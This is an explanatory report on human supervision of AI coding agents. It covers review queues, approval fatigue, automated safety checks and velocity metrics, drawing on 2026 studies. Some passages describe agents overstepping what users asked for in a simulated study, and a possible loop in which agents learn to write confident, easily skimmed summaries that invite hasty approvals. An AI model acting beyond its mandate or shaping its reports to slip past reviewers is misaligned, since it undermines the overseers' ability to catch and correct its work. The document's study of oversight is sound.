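Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the answer is in the records, and a 50 percent chance that a search will find it if it is there. The first search then has a 30 percent chance of success. The chance falls to 21 percent after one failure and 14 percent after two, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't in the records. An agent with nothing else to do should search until it reaches a certain number of failures, then ask the person. The more an interruption disrupts the person's work, the longer the agent should search first.

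Wang and colleagues show that it can be better for an agent to ask its question sooner when it has other work to do. If the payments agent needs a ruling on delivery charges but still has other code to write, it can write that code until the engineer answers. Searching the records for the answer itself would take it away from that work. An agent with nothing else to do wastes time while it waits, so it may as well check the records first.

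In one of their examples, the person is available half the time and the records contain the answer half the time. An idle agent searches the records first and needs the person in 50 percent of cases. An agent with some work left asks at once. It gets an immediate answer half the time, and its search fails in half of the remaining cases, so it needs the person in 75 percent of cases. Asking at once is still the better choice overall. Letting agents withdraw questions can have a similar effect, because it makes asking early less of a commitment. The shop therefore shouldn't assume that the agent with the fewest questions makes the best use of the engineer's time.

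The order in which the person answers questions also matters, and giving each question a fixed priority can't always produce the best order. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one agent has an urgent question that it could probably resolve from the records, and a second has a less urgent question that it probably couldn't. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer the urgent question first. But if a third agent has a question that only the person can answer, it becomes better to answer the second agent first and let the first search the records, because the search will probably succeed and leave the person free to answer the third.

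Finding the best plan for a large group takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues estimate how much each pair of tasks delays the other by sharing a person. The controller adds up these estimates to approximate the best plan. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the resulting plans had an average cost 0.07 percent higher than the best possible plan. Their cost was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of simple rules such as always asking, or searching once and then asking. Compared with a method that ignores how agents delay one another, the cost was 2.3 percent lower with four tasks and 12.1 percent lower with 48.

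In the model, the person never gets tired or gives a wrong answer, so adding agents only makes the queue longer. The 48 tasks are therefore not a recommended span of control.

Wang and colleagues also tested the method with agents running on an OpenAI model. The agents had to choose suppliers without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date, and a script played the human. When the human was available only a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the method saved an average of 11.2 percent compared with ignoring the other agents. The saving varied widely across the ten sets of tasks, and it disappeared when the human was always available and searches were expensive.

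For the shop, the method could reduce unnecessary interruptions, which would give the engineer more time between stops. But it assumes that an agent recognises when it lacks information and never acts on a guess. In the 12-cent case, neither agent recognised that it needed to ask a question. The model also leaves out the time needed to check finished work. A good system for handling questions could give the engineer more time for this review, but the engineer would still have to do it.

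### Ten agents, or two or three

Practitioners' advice varies as much as the results of the drone experiments. Brian Elliott, a former Google and Slack executive who now advises companies on the future of work, said in a Financial Times column republished by The Irish Times that he had heard people say engineers should use ten agents at once. He called that a massive cognitive load and has learned to run no more than two or three himself.

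By this formula, if every stop takes eight minutes, an engineer running ten agents needs each to work alone for 72 minutes, or about 106 minutes if the engineer is to be busy no more than 70 percent of the time. For three agents, the figures are 16 and about 26 minutes. Ten may be realistic for long, independent jobs that need little explanation, and two or three for work that raises a question every quarter of an hour. However, Elliott's limit is based on one person's experience, and the people who recommend ten may not be reading everything their agents produce.

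The column uses "AI brain fry" for the mental overload of keeping track of AI subordinates that work very fast and never rest. It gives no figures for how common this is or how many agents it takes to cause it. Drone research supports the general concern. Cummings and Mitchell note that operators lose track of the situation when overloaded, as well as when bored.

The column also says that agents tend to fail without the crash or error message that other software would produce. Any estimate of how many agents one person can supervise that is based on how often agents ask for help will miss these failures.

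### What longer runs do to the number

As agents run for longer without stopping, the formula allows more of them per person. The result depends on the ratio between the two durations, however, and a longer run usually leaves the supervisor with more to catch up on:

| Time unattended | Attention at each stop | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 8 minutes | 4 agents |
| 45 minutes | 8 minutes | 6 agents |
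| 45 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 agents |
| 2 hours | 8 minutes | 16 agents |
| 2 hours | 40 minutes | 4 agents |

If catching up on an agent's work takes proportionately longer after a longer run, the number of agents one person can supervise doesn't change. The longest runs in Claude Code had already passed 45 minutes by early 2026, so it matters in practice which row applies. After two hours, the engineer might need only eight minutes to catch up with an agent that keeps a clear record of its decisions, but could need all afternoon for one that has rewritten half the refund system.

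Longer runs also give a mistake more time to spread before anyone sees it. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, warn that supervision becomes harder when agents are opaque, change as they work and delegate tasks to one another. The operator understands the system less well, has more to supervise and has less time to step in. They conclude that an organisation can't assume it has human oversight just because an operator is present. They didn't measure how much worse supervision gets, and military command is far more pressured than an online shop. But an engineer who returns after two hours to work that four agents have handed to one another has much the same difficulty understanding what happened.

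To apply the formula to its own work, an office needs only a record of how long its agents run and how long each stop takes. A team whose agents process invoices might find that most run for hours on routine bills, while one disputed delivery takes a clerk half the morning. The average would hide this difference, so the team should record difficult cases separately and include the time spent checking results.

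Olsen and Goodrich also suggest adding robots until the team's performance stops improving. The shop could adapt this method to test whether the engineer can supervise eight agents, starting with two and adding one each week. A colleague could plant a few known faults in a test copy of the code and record how many the engineer catches, rather than counting finished features. If the engineer catches every fault with three agents but misses half with five, then five is too many, even if all five are busy.

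## What happens to human review when agents produce faster

The shop decides to stay with four coding agents. Each now finishes ten changes a day, so 40 pull requests arrive daily. The engineer is busy answering the agents' questions, so the shop asks another programmer to spend six hours a day on code review. A careful review takes 12 minutes, so the reviewer can finish 30 a day. Ten pull requests are left unreviewed after the first day, 50 after the first week and 200 after four weeks. By then, a new pull request waits almost seven working days for review.

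### The review queue

Code review behaves like any other queue. The arrival rate is the number of changes that the agents submit per day, and the review rate is the number that the reviewer can finish. The shop has four ways to stop the backlog growing:

- Cut each review to nine minutes, so that the reviewer finishes 40 a day.
- Review 75 percent of the changes and let ten a day through unread.
- Add a second reviewer, which raises the review rate to 60 a day.
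- Slow the agents down to 30 changes a day.

Only the second reviewer creates any slack. The other three options make the two rates equal, which isn't enough, because changes don't arrive at even intervals and some take longer to read than others. For a queue with random arrivals and varying review times, the textbook formula is:

average time until reviewed = 1 / (review rate − arrival rate)

The result includes the review itself and is in review days of six hours. If the agents submit 24 changes a day and the reviewer can finish 30, the average is 1 / (30 − 24), or a sixth of a day, which is one hour. With the same reviewer and other arrival rates, it is:

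| Changes per day | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time until reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 24 minutes |
| 20 | 67% | 36 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 1 hour |
| 27 | 90% | 2 hours |
| 29 | 97% | 6 hours |
| 30 | 100% | No stable average; the wait keeps growing |

Review delays grow well before a reviewer reaches full capacity because the reviewer can't save idle time for later. A quiet hour in the morning doesn't help when three agents finish at once in the afternoon. A reviewer who is busy 80 percent of the time soon clears the backlog, but one who is busy 97 percent of the time may still be working through it the next day. Agents that start together may also finish together, which would make the waits longer than the table shows.

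With 40 changes arriving a day, the reviewer would have to finish 46 a day, at under eight minutes each, to bring the average down to an hour. The reviewer could instead keep spending 12 minutes on each change but read only 60 percent of them, or the shop could limit each agent to six changes a day. A second reviewer would cut the average to about 20 minutes but would take another six hours of a programmer's day.

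Reviewing every output for nine minutes takes the same six hours as reviewing 75 percent of them for 12 minutes each. If the shop picks the 75 percent at random, the shorter reviews are better only if they catch more than three quarters of the faults that longer reviews of the same outputs would. Review coverage, the share of outputs that a person has examined before release, is 100 percent with the shorter reviews and 75 percent with the longer ones, but it doesn't show which approach catches more faults. If nobody chooses between them, the reviewer will probably speed up, since other people can see how long the queue is but not which lines the reviewer skipped.

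### What reviewers report

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) studied how reviewers are coping at a large multinational software company. The researchers don't name the company, but three of the four work at Microsoft and the fourth did the work during an internship there. They interviewed 24 developers, most chosen for their heavy review loads. Between 29 July and 21 August 2026, they also surveyed a random sample of developers who had recently commented on code, and analysed 2,590 responses. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, so most figures come from a few hundred people.

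Of the 322 respondents who answered questions about how reviewing had changed, 71 percent said their own reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. AI tools help make this possible by fixing small faults before a person looks at the code. But reviewers also have too much code to read closely, so some have time only for the overall design. More of the design work now reaches reviewers, too. Forty-four percent said authors discuss a design with them less before writing the code, since an AI tool can build a trial version so quickly, while 20 percent disagreed. Fifty-six percent said they spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, and 15 percent disagreed.

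The shift has a drawback, as the shop's 12-cent refunds show. The design of the refund feature was fine, but one number had the wrong unit.

Newman and colleagues asked how often reviewers met particular problems and whether these had become more or less common since developers began writing code with AI:

| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
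| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| Extra time spent on a poorly explained change | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Code that was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

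Large changes and poor explanations make each review take longer, while colleagues press reviewers to finish sooner. One interviewee said of impatient authors that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another had tried to correct an author's AI tool through review comments, which the author merely passed along, and felt that all the responsibility had moved to the reviewer. Reviewers used to read less closely when a colleague's code was usually sound, but they can no longer rely on that record because they can't tell how much of the code the colleague has looked at. Descriptions of changes have improved, probably because AI tools write them readily.

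Overall, 56 percent said it had become harder to keep up with reviews, while 22 percent said it had become easier. Respondents also found reviewing more mentally draining than before, by 56 percent to 24 percent. By 62 percent to 19 percent, they felt less able to use reviews to mentor the author, which matters if junior developers are to become competent reviewers.

Eighty-two percent of respondents had used AI to review code. Newman and colleagues checked whether these people, or those who saw more AI comments on the code they reviewed, had less difficulty keeping up, and none of their four measures showed that they did. People who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because those with the longest queues had the most reason to try it. The survey can't show what caused what.

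Yet 78 percent thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68 percent thought it had made them faster. Both can be true if the number of changes rises as fast as the review rate, or if reviewers use some of the time saved to check the AI's comments. Of those who had seen AI comments on code under review, 89 percent checked whether the comments were valid. More than half of respondents said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time.

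Respondents also picked the two most helpful remedies from those they had used or seen. The leading choices, with two others that bear directly on the queue, were:

| Remedy | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| The author reviews the change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| The reviewer gets more context on the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down its unwritten knowledge of the code | 40% | 19% |
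| Management encourages or rewards review | 27% | 16% |
| The change must be ready before anyone requests a review | 41% | 15% |
| The system blocks changes over a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |

Most of the remedies people favoured take effect before the reviewer opens the change. Adding reviewers, the most straightforward remedy according to the formula, ranked lower. However, the ranking partly reflects which remedies people had encountered. Only 12 percent had encountered training sessions for reviewers, but 10 percent put them in their top two, so nearly everyone who had tried them thought well of them.

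Newman and colleagues collected opinions about review and didn't count the faults that reviewers missed. Only 9 percent of those invited took part, all at one company that gives its staff generous access to AI. The interviews and the survey also disagree in places. Interviewees complained of seeing the same mistakes repeatedly, while survey respondents said this happened less than before, so people with the heaviest review loads may have a worse experience than the average developer.

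### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue sets in when requests come so often that people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving" (Anthropic, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*). Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A tired reviewer might approve the payments agent's code without reading it, while a reviewer with automation bias might read it, notice the odd unit and assume the agent had a good reason for it.

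Fatigue is clearest in permission requests, where an agent asks to take a single action, such as deleting a file. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered survey questions about these requests, nearly half said they read them carefully, a third skimmed them and 21 percent approved them by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. Interviewees blamed familiarity, deadlines and the number of requests, and one said that stopping to click every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent.

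People relax more about some requests than others. In the same survey, 77 percent said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent said they did so for unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to save attention, but it fails when a dangerous request looks routine.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that these self-reports are too favorable. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, gave them coding work, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more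 requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than someone guarding a company's database. Anthropic also used the results to justify a new default setting in which an automated check replaces most requests. Even so, the test counted missed dangers directly, and 13.6 percent would need a very large correction to look safe. Users do push back when the question is more meaningful, rejecting 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes.

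Fewer approval requests don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of an agent's work with email, purchases and personal data. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, another left the decisions to a model, and a third wrote rules beforehand that set spending, sending, deleting and reading private information to "allow", "ask" or "never".

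The rule-writers saw about 11 requests on average, compared with 18 for people who had to decide on every action, but the share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Fatigue can't easily explain the difference, since the group with more requests did better. Writing rules may have made people feel protected, but the groups differed in several ways and Yan didn't isolate the cause. The tasks resemble ordinary office work more than software development, so the problem isn't confined to programmers.

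The best evidence on finished code comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which covers 11,429 reviews of AI agents' pull requests in public software projects, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Many of the rest ended in comments without a decision. About half the reviewers became more approving, and 28 percent became less so.

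Over the same seven months, approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Comments on specific lines dropped by 22 percent from the first tenth of reviews to the last. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the early half to 13.5 in the late half, which looks like a growing queue but doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

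Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But reviewers would also leave fewer comments if the code had fewer problems. The agents' developers released updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality. Approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence that better agents are not the whole explanation. However, each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

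### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared at the rare moments when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues say that people overseeing agents likewise stop gathering evidence and questioning results, lose track of what the system is doing, and gradually lose the skills needed to catch its mistakes.

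Anthropic's test is good evidence for the part of this claim about attention over a few hours, because the decline from 17 to 5 percent happened within a working session. But a break or a change of task might well restore the tester's attention.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on falling vigilance, reduced critical thinking and "deskilling" among people who rely on AI, as well as developers' accounts of feeling distant from their code. They also cite what they call initial evidence from a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But brain activity during essay writing is very different from the ability to find a fault in a payment system. Testing the same overseers before and after months of supervising agents would settle the matter, but none of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues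 describe comes from such a test.

Programmers lose skill by delegating the coding, not by overseeing agents, so the slogan is also wrong about the cause. A programmer who stops writing code will lose practice whether or not they oversee an agent. Someone who oversees agents three days a week and writes code on the other two might lose very little. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend regular exercises in which overseers do the underlying task without AI.

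They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise partway through a long plan. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting will be harder than it was with search engines.

A more speculative worry is that hasty approvals could train future agents to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that invite more hasty approvals. This could happen if developers treat each approval as a sign of good work. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened. Salerno and colleagues advise similar caution for permission systems that learn from their users, since repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect tiredness rather than a considered preference.

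### The dispute over dropping human review

Some developers want to end human review of code altogether. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, published on 6 February, McCarthy (2026) lists the rules his team adopted at StrongDM, which makes security software. One rule is that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". People write specifications and scenarios that state what the software should do, and agents write the code and test it until the results are satisfactory. The only other work reserved for people is correcting the system as a whole. Willison, who had seen a demonstration, links this approach to the "Dark Factory", a term for software production in which nobody looks at the code. The term comes from unlit factories where only robots work.

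The rule is more defensible than it may sound, because human reviewers miss a great deal and a rushed approval can give false confidence. It also directs people's attention to what the software does. A scenario that followed one refund from request to payment would have caught the shop's 12-cent fault. But somebody has to think of each scenario. If nobody imagines a customer requesting two partial refunds at once, the agents may never test that case, and no reader will come across the problem by chance.

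The approach is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Over 220 working days, that comes to $220,000 per engineer, which in many places would pay for a second reviewer.

By contrast, OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains an operating system, require human review of every pull request. Newman and colleagues report that both cite security and the need for human responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach inverts how people assign responsibility for software and that existing regulation isn't ready for it.

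A rule that a person must review everything ensures that a named person approves each change, even if they don't read it carefully. If 40 changes arrive and reviewers have time for 30, the shop could comply by cutting each review to nine minutes, or even two. At one company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI, automated review largely replaced human review as the load grew. A review requirement therefore needs a limit on how much work each reviewer takes on.

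Newman and colleagues observe that vendors, standards bodies and anecdotes on social media dominate this debate. The debate lacks a count of the faults that reach customers under each rule. Until someone provides one, the shop can decide when to require human review based on the possible damage, skipping it for a new page layout but not for code that sends money.

### What each remedy leaves unexamined

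Sampling is the easiest remedy to organise. If the reviewer reads a random 60 percent of changes, 16 a day go out unread. A fault that appears in only one change has a 40 percent chance of being among them, so sampling is a poor way to catch a rare, expensive error. It works much better against repeated mistakes. If the same fault appears in three changes, the reviewer has a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.4³) of opening at least one of them. A random sample also gives the shop a fair estimate of how often its agents make mistakes that the reviewer can recognise.

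Ranking by risk puts the reviewer's time where a mistake would do the most harm, but only if the person or tool doing the ranking gets it right. In the shop, the payments agent's code would rank high, while the records agent's change might rank low because it only adds a place to store a number. A reviewer who read only the payments code would miss the confusion between euros and cents. The shop should therefore rank whole features and have the reviewer read all the changes for a feature together.

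Review by other agents takes almost no human time, and for narrow questions it can easily outperform people. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked only six that it had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 and let 110 through. But deciding whether a command is dangerous is much simpler than deciding whether a refund system does what the shop wants. In Liu's experiment, a reviewing agent at the end of the work added little. An agent reviewer can also share the author's misunderstanding, especially if both work from the same incomplete brief.

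Smaller changes are easier to understand, and large ones were the most common complaint in the survey. But splitting changes doesn't reduce the amount of code to review. If the shop halves every change, 80 arrive a day at six minutes each, which still takes eight hours. One extra minute to open each change and recall its purpose would add 80 minutes. Splitting also makes it easier to miss a fault in how the pieces fit together, as with euros and cents.

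Checks before submission were the most popular option in the survey, and they should reduce the number of unready changes and shorten reviews. When an agent writes the code, these checks fall to the engineer who runs the agent, who is the nearest thing to an author. Spending five minutes on each of 40 changes would take the engineer more than three hours, so some of the reviewers' work moves to the engineer. The engineer can catch careless errors and explain what a change is for, but may repeat a misunderstanding from the original request.

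The shop would do best to combine these. If ten of the 40 daily changes affect payments or customer records, the reviewer could spend 18 minutes on each of those, three hours in total, and 12 minutes on each of nine others picked at random. That takes just under five of the six hours and leaves slack for busy afternoons. Only tests and an agent reviewer would check the remaining 21. Human review would fall to 48 percent of changes, but the riskiest code would get a longer reading than it does now.

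The shop could also plant faults, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, to check whether the reviewer is still paying attention. A reviewer who misses one could take a break or change tasks. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. Such checks are a form of staff monitoring, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and a manager could misuse the results in a pay review. The shop should promise beforehand to use the results only to adjust the workload.

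A team whose agents pay invoices could divide its attention in the same way. A person would check every payment to a new supplier or a changed bank account, plus a random sample of the rest. The team would have to hold the sampled payments until someone had checked them. Checking them afterwards would still show how often the agents make mistakes, but the money would already have left the account.

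## What velocity metrics count and what they miss

At the end of the month, the head of payments tells the shop's directors that the team has merged 800 pull requests, twice its monthly total before it started using agents. This is a velocity metric, a measure of how much work a team produces in a given period. The number is correct, but it doesn't show how many of those changes anyone read.

Companies commonly use five such measures:

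| Measure | What it records when an agent does the work | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | Changes that entered the shared code | How large they were and whether a person read them |
| Lines of code | Text the agent added or changed | Whether a shorter version would have worked as well |
| Cycle time | Hours from the first saved change to the merge | Whether a fast merge followed a quick review or none |
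| Tasks closed | Entries marked as finished | Whether anyone needed the work, since an agent can create tasks as well as close them |
| Tokens used | Text the model read and wrote | Whether anything useful came of it |

None of these metrics was a good measure of human programmers either. But a programmer who wrote 500 lines had at least thought about them for a while, so the line count gave some indication of how much attention a person had paid to the code. It is a much weaker indication when an agent writes the lines in a few minutes.

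Fixing mistakes also raises most of the counts. When the shop corrects the 12-cent refunds, it adds a merged pull request, a closed task, and more lines and tokens, so it looks more productive on four of the five measures than if the feature had worked the first time.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks what happened, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

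The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's own measure of output, which counts only merged changes and includes engineers who produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31.

Working out how much of this was due to AI is harder. Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would be misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues. He and colleagues instead compared each developer with their own earlier record. Suppose a developer opened 20 pull requests per month before starting to use AI and 26 afterwards, a rise of 30 percent. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, because of a deadline or the new target. If colleagues whose use of AI didn't change went from 20 to 22 over the same months, a rise of 10 percent, then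 the rise attributed to AI is 1.30 / 1.10 − 1, or about 18 percent.

This is called a difference-in-differences design because it subtracts the colleagues' change from the developer's. (The study uses logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction.) The design is "staggered" because developers started using AI in different months, so the result doesn't depend on a single date when something else in the company might also have changed.

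The method assumes that without AI, the developer's output would have changed as much as the colleagues' did. Output was flat in the months before developers adopted AI, which supports the assumption. But if a developer started working harder in the same month they first tried AI, the estimated effect of AI would include the effect of the extra effort.

Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12 percent. The gain grew as developers used AI more, with output reaching about 1.5 times its earlier level after three months and double after nine. Output barely moved when the target was announced. The gain averaged 44 percent in the company's repositories created since 2022 but only 12 percent in older ones, and that smaller gain could be due to chance. A company with mostly old code should therefore expect a smaller gain.

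He and colleagues are more confident that AI raised output than about how much, which seems right. Their main estimate, which excludes company-wide changes in each month, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The rest of the doubling happened across the company over the same period, and they can't tell what caused it. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, put the average gain at 14 and 18 percent, but neither is statistically significant by the usual standard. They argue that these methods understate a gain that builds up over time.

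Spending also grew faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. Claude Code spending per pull request therefore rose from less than $2 to roughly $19. That is still small compared with an engineer's pay, but it excludes the company's other AI coding tool and the time people spent on review.

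### Who read the extra changes

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review.

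Much of the remaining human review was thin. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. People didn't review less overall, though. For every 100 pull requests in the original volume, the number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65, but this increase was far too slow to keep up with the agents.

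This was hard to see in overall cycle time, which improved because more changes skipped review and comment by a person. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of all changes took more than 66 hours, and that figure then fell. For changes that a person reviewed and commented on, the same figure was about 63 hours before the rush, peaked near 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. A manager who saw only the overall figure might have concluded that review had recovered.

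### What flat revert rates leave open

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If weaker review had let a lot of broken code through, that share should have risen. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it is fairly good evidence, because code that crashes a product tends to get noticed and removed quickly.

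Other faults don't lead to a revert. After three weeks of 12-cent refunds, the shop would probably correct the unit and keep the feature, since customers were already using it. Its revert rate would then be zero. A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault, so a company that reads less of its code may revert less for that reason alone. And the rate can fall while reverts rise. Each developer's reverts increased by a factor of 1.4, but the rate fell because their pull requests increased by a factor of 1.8.

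He and his colleagues therefore also looked at bug fixes. These grew by a factor of 2.6 per developer, faster than any other type of work, but the data don't show whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general. This check covers only fixes by the same developer within 7 or 14 days, so it would have missed the fault at the shop, which took three weeks to surface.

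He and his colleagues acknowledge that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also consider the company close to a best case because it had generous budgets and many new repositories, so other companies should probably expect smaller gains.

### From code to releases to profit

A merged change is still some way from a product that anybody uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain survives each step. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. For developers who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, activity grew by these factors:

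| Stage | Activity after adoption, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases rose by only 30 percent, and a company could truthfully report either figure. The doubling at He and colleagues' company fits this pattern because its chosen measure stopped at the merge, before most of the drop-off between commits and releases.

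Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by human bottlenecks. They estimate how easily AI output can replace human work at each stage, on a scale where zero means not at all, and arrive at 0.25. In the standard formula for combining two inputs, with equal weight on each, that gives:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output to 1.21, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it only to 1.26. The equal weights are assumed for illustration, but the example shows why a team can write far more code and ship only a little more software.

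Releases are an imperfect measure too, since one release can contain many more improvements than the last. They were also becoming more frequent before agents arrived. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that new software packages averaged 6 updates in their first year in 2014, 10 in 2019 and 13 after the launch of ChatGPT. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute part of that older trend to AI.

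How people use the software is a better test. In four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no rise in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where even a small, crude tool can be very valuable to the few people who need it.

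*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with a different method. The paper estimates that AI writes 29 percent of functions (small, self-contained pieces of code) in the programming language Python in the United States, but has raised programmers' output of code by only 3.6 percent.

Profit is even further removed from what velocity metrics count. In the McKinsey survey, Tinkoff and colleagues found that 80 percent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37 percent said it had contributed to their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and tax, a common measure of profit). A year earlier, Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) had reported 39 percent for EBIT. The share barely changed while more organisations began using AI at scale.

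These are individual respondents' opinions about all kinds of AI, so they are weak evidence about agent teams. A count of everyone who saw any effect also misses growth among companies that had already seen one. However, the share of respondents who attributed at least 5 percent of EBIT to AI and called its impact significant stayed at about 6 percent. People may overrate their own productivity, or the time they save may not yet have gone into anything customers pay for.

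### When the measure becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". People start to work on the number instead of the thing it was meant to represent. This happened in 2026 at Amazon, where employees had built a leaderboard called KiroRank that ranked staff by the tokens they used. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that some employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Several admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated, one of them after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

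Amazon closed the leaderboard in late May. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* reports that the company confirmed the closure and described the ranking as informal. The official announcement instead said the leaderboard was closed because it had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI.

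Amazon had told employees that token use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several believed their managers were watching it anyway. A measure can therefore become a target without a bonus attached, if people think somebody important looks at it. Fortune (2026) reports that some Meta employees left agents running for hours to raise their token totals. The top user went through 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which Fortune estimates could have cost more than $1.4 million. Meta says the employee who built the ranking took it down without being asked.

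Tokens are an especially bad target because an agent can use any number of them without producing anything. Merged pull requests are harder to inflate, though a developer can split one change into four. He et al. looked for such splitting and found little sign of it. The median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share of tiny changes fell. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

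Even so, the count of merged pull requests no longer measured the same thing. In early 2025, a second person had almost certainly reviewed any pull request merged at that company, but by April 2026 nearly a third were merged without that review. This could happen without anyone cheating, because the target rewarded merging and review was the slowest part of getting a change merged.

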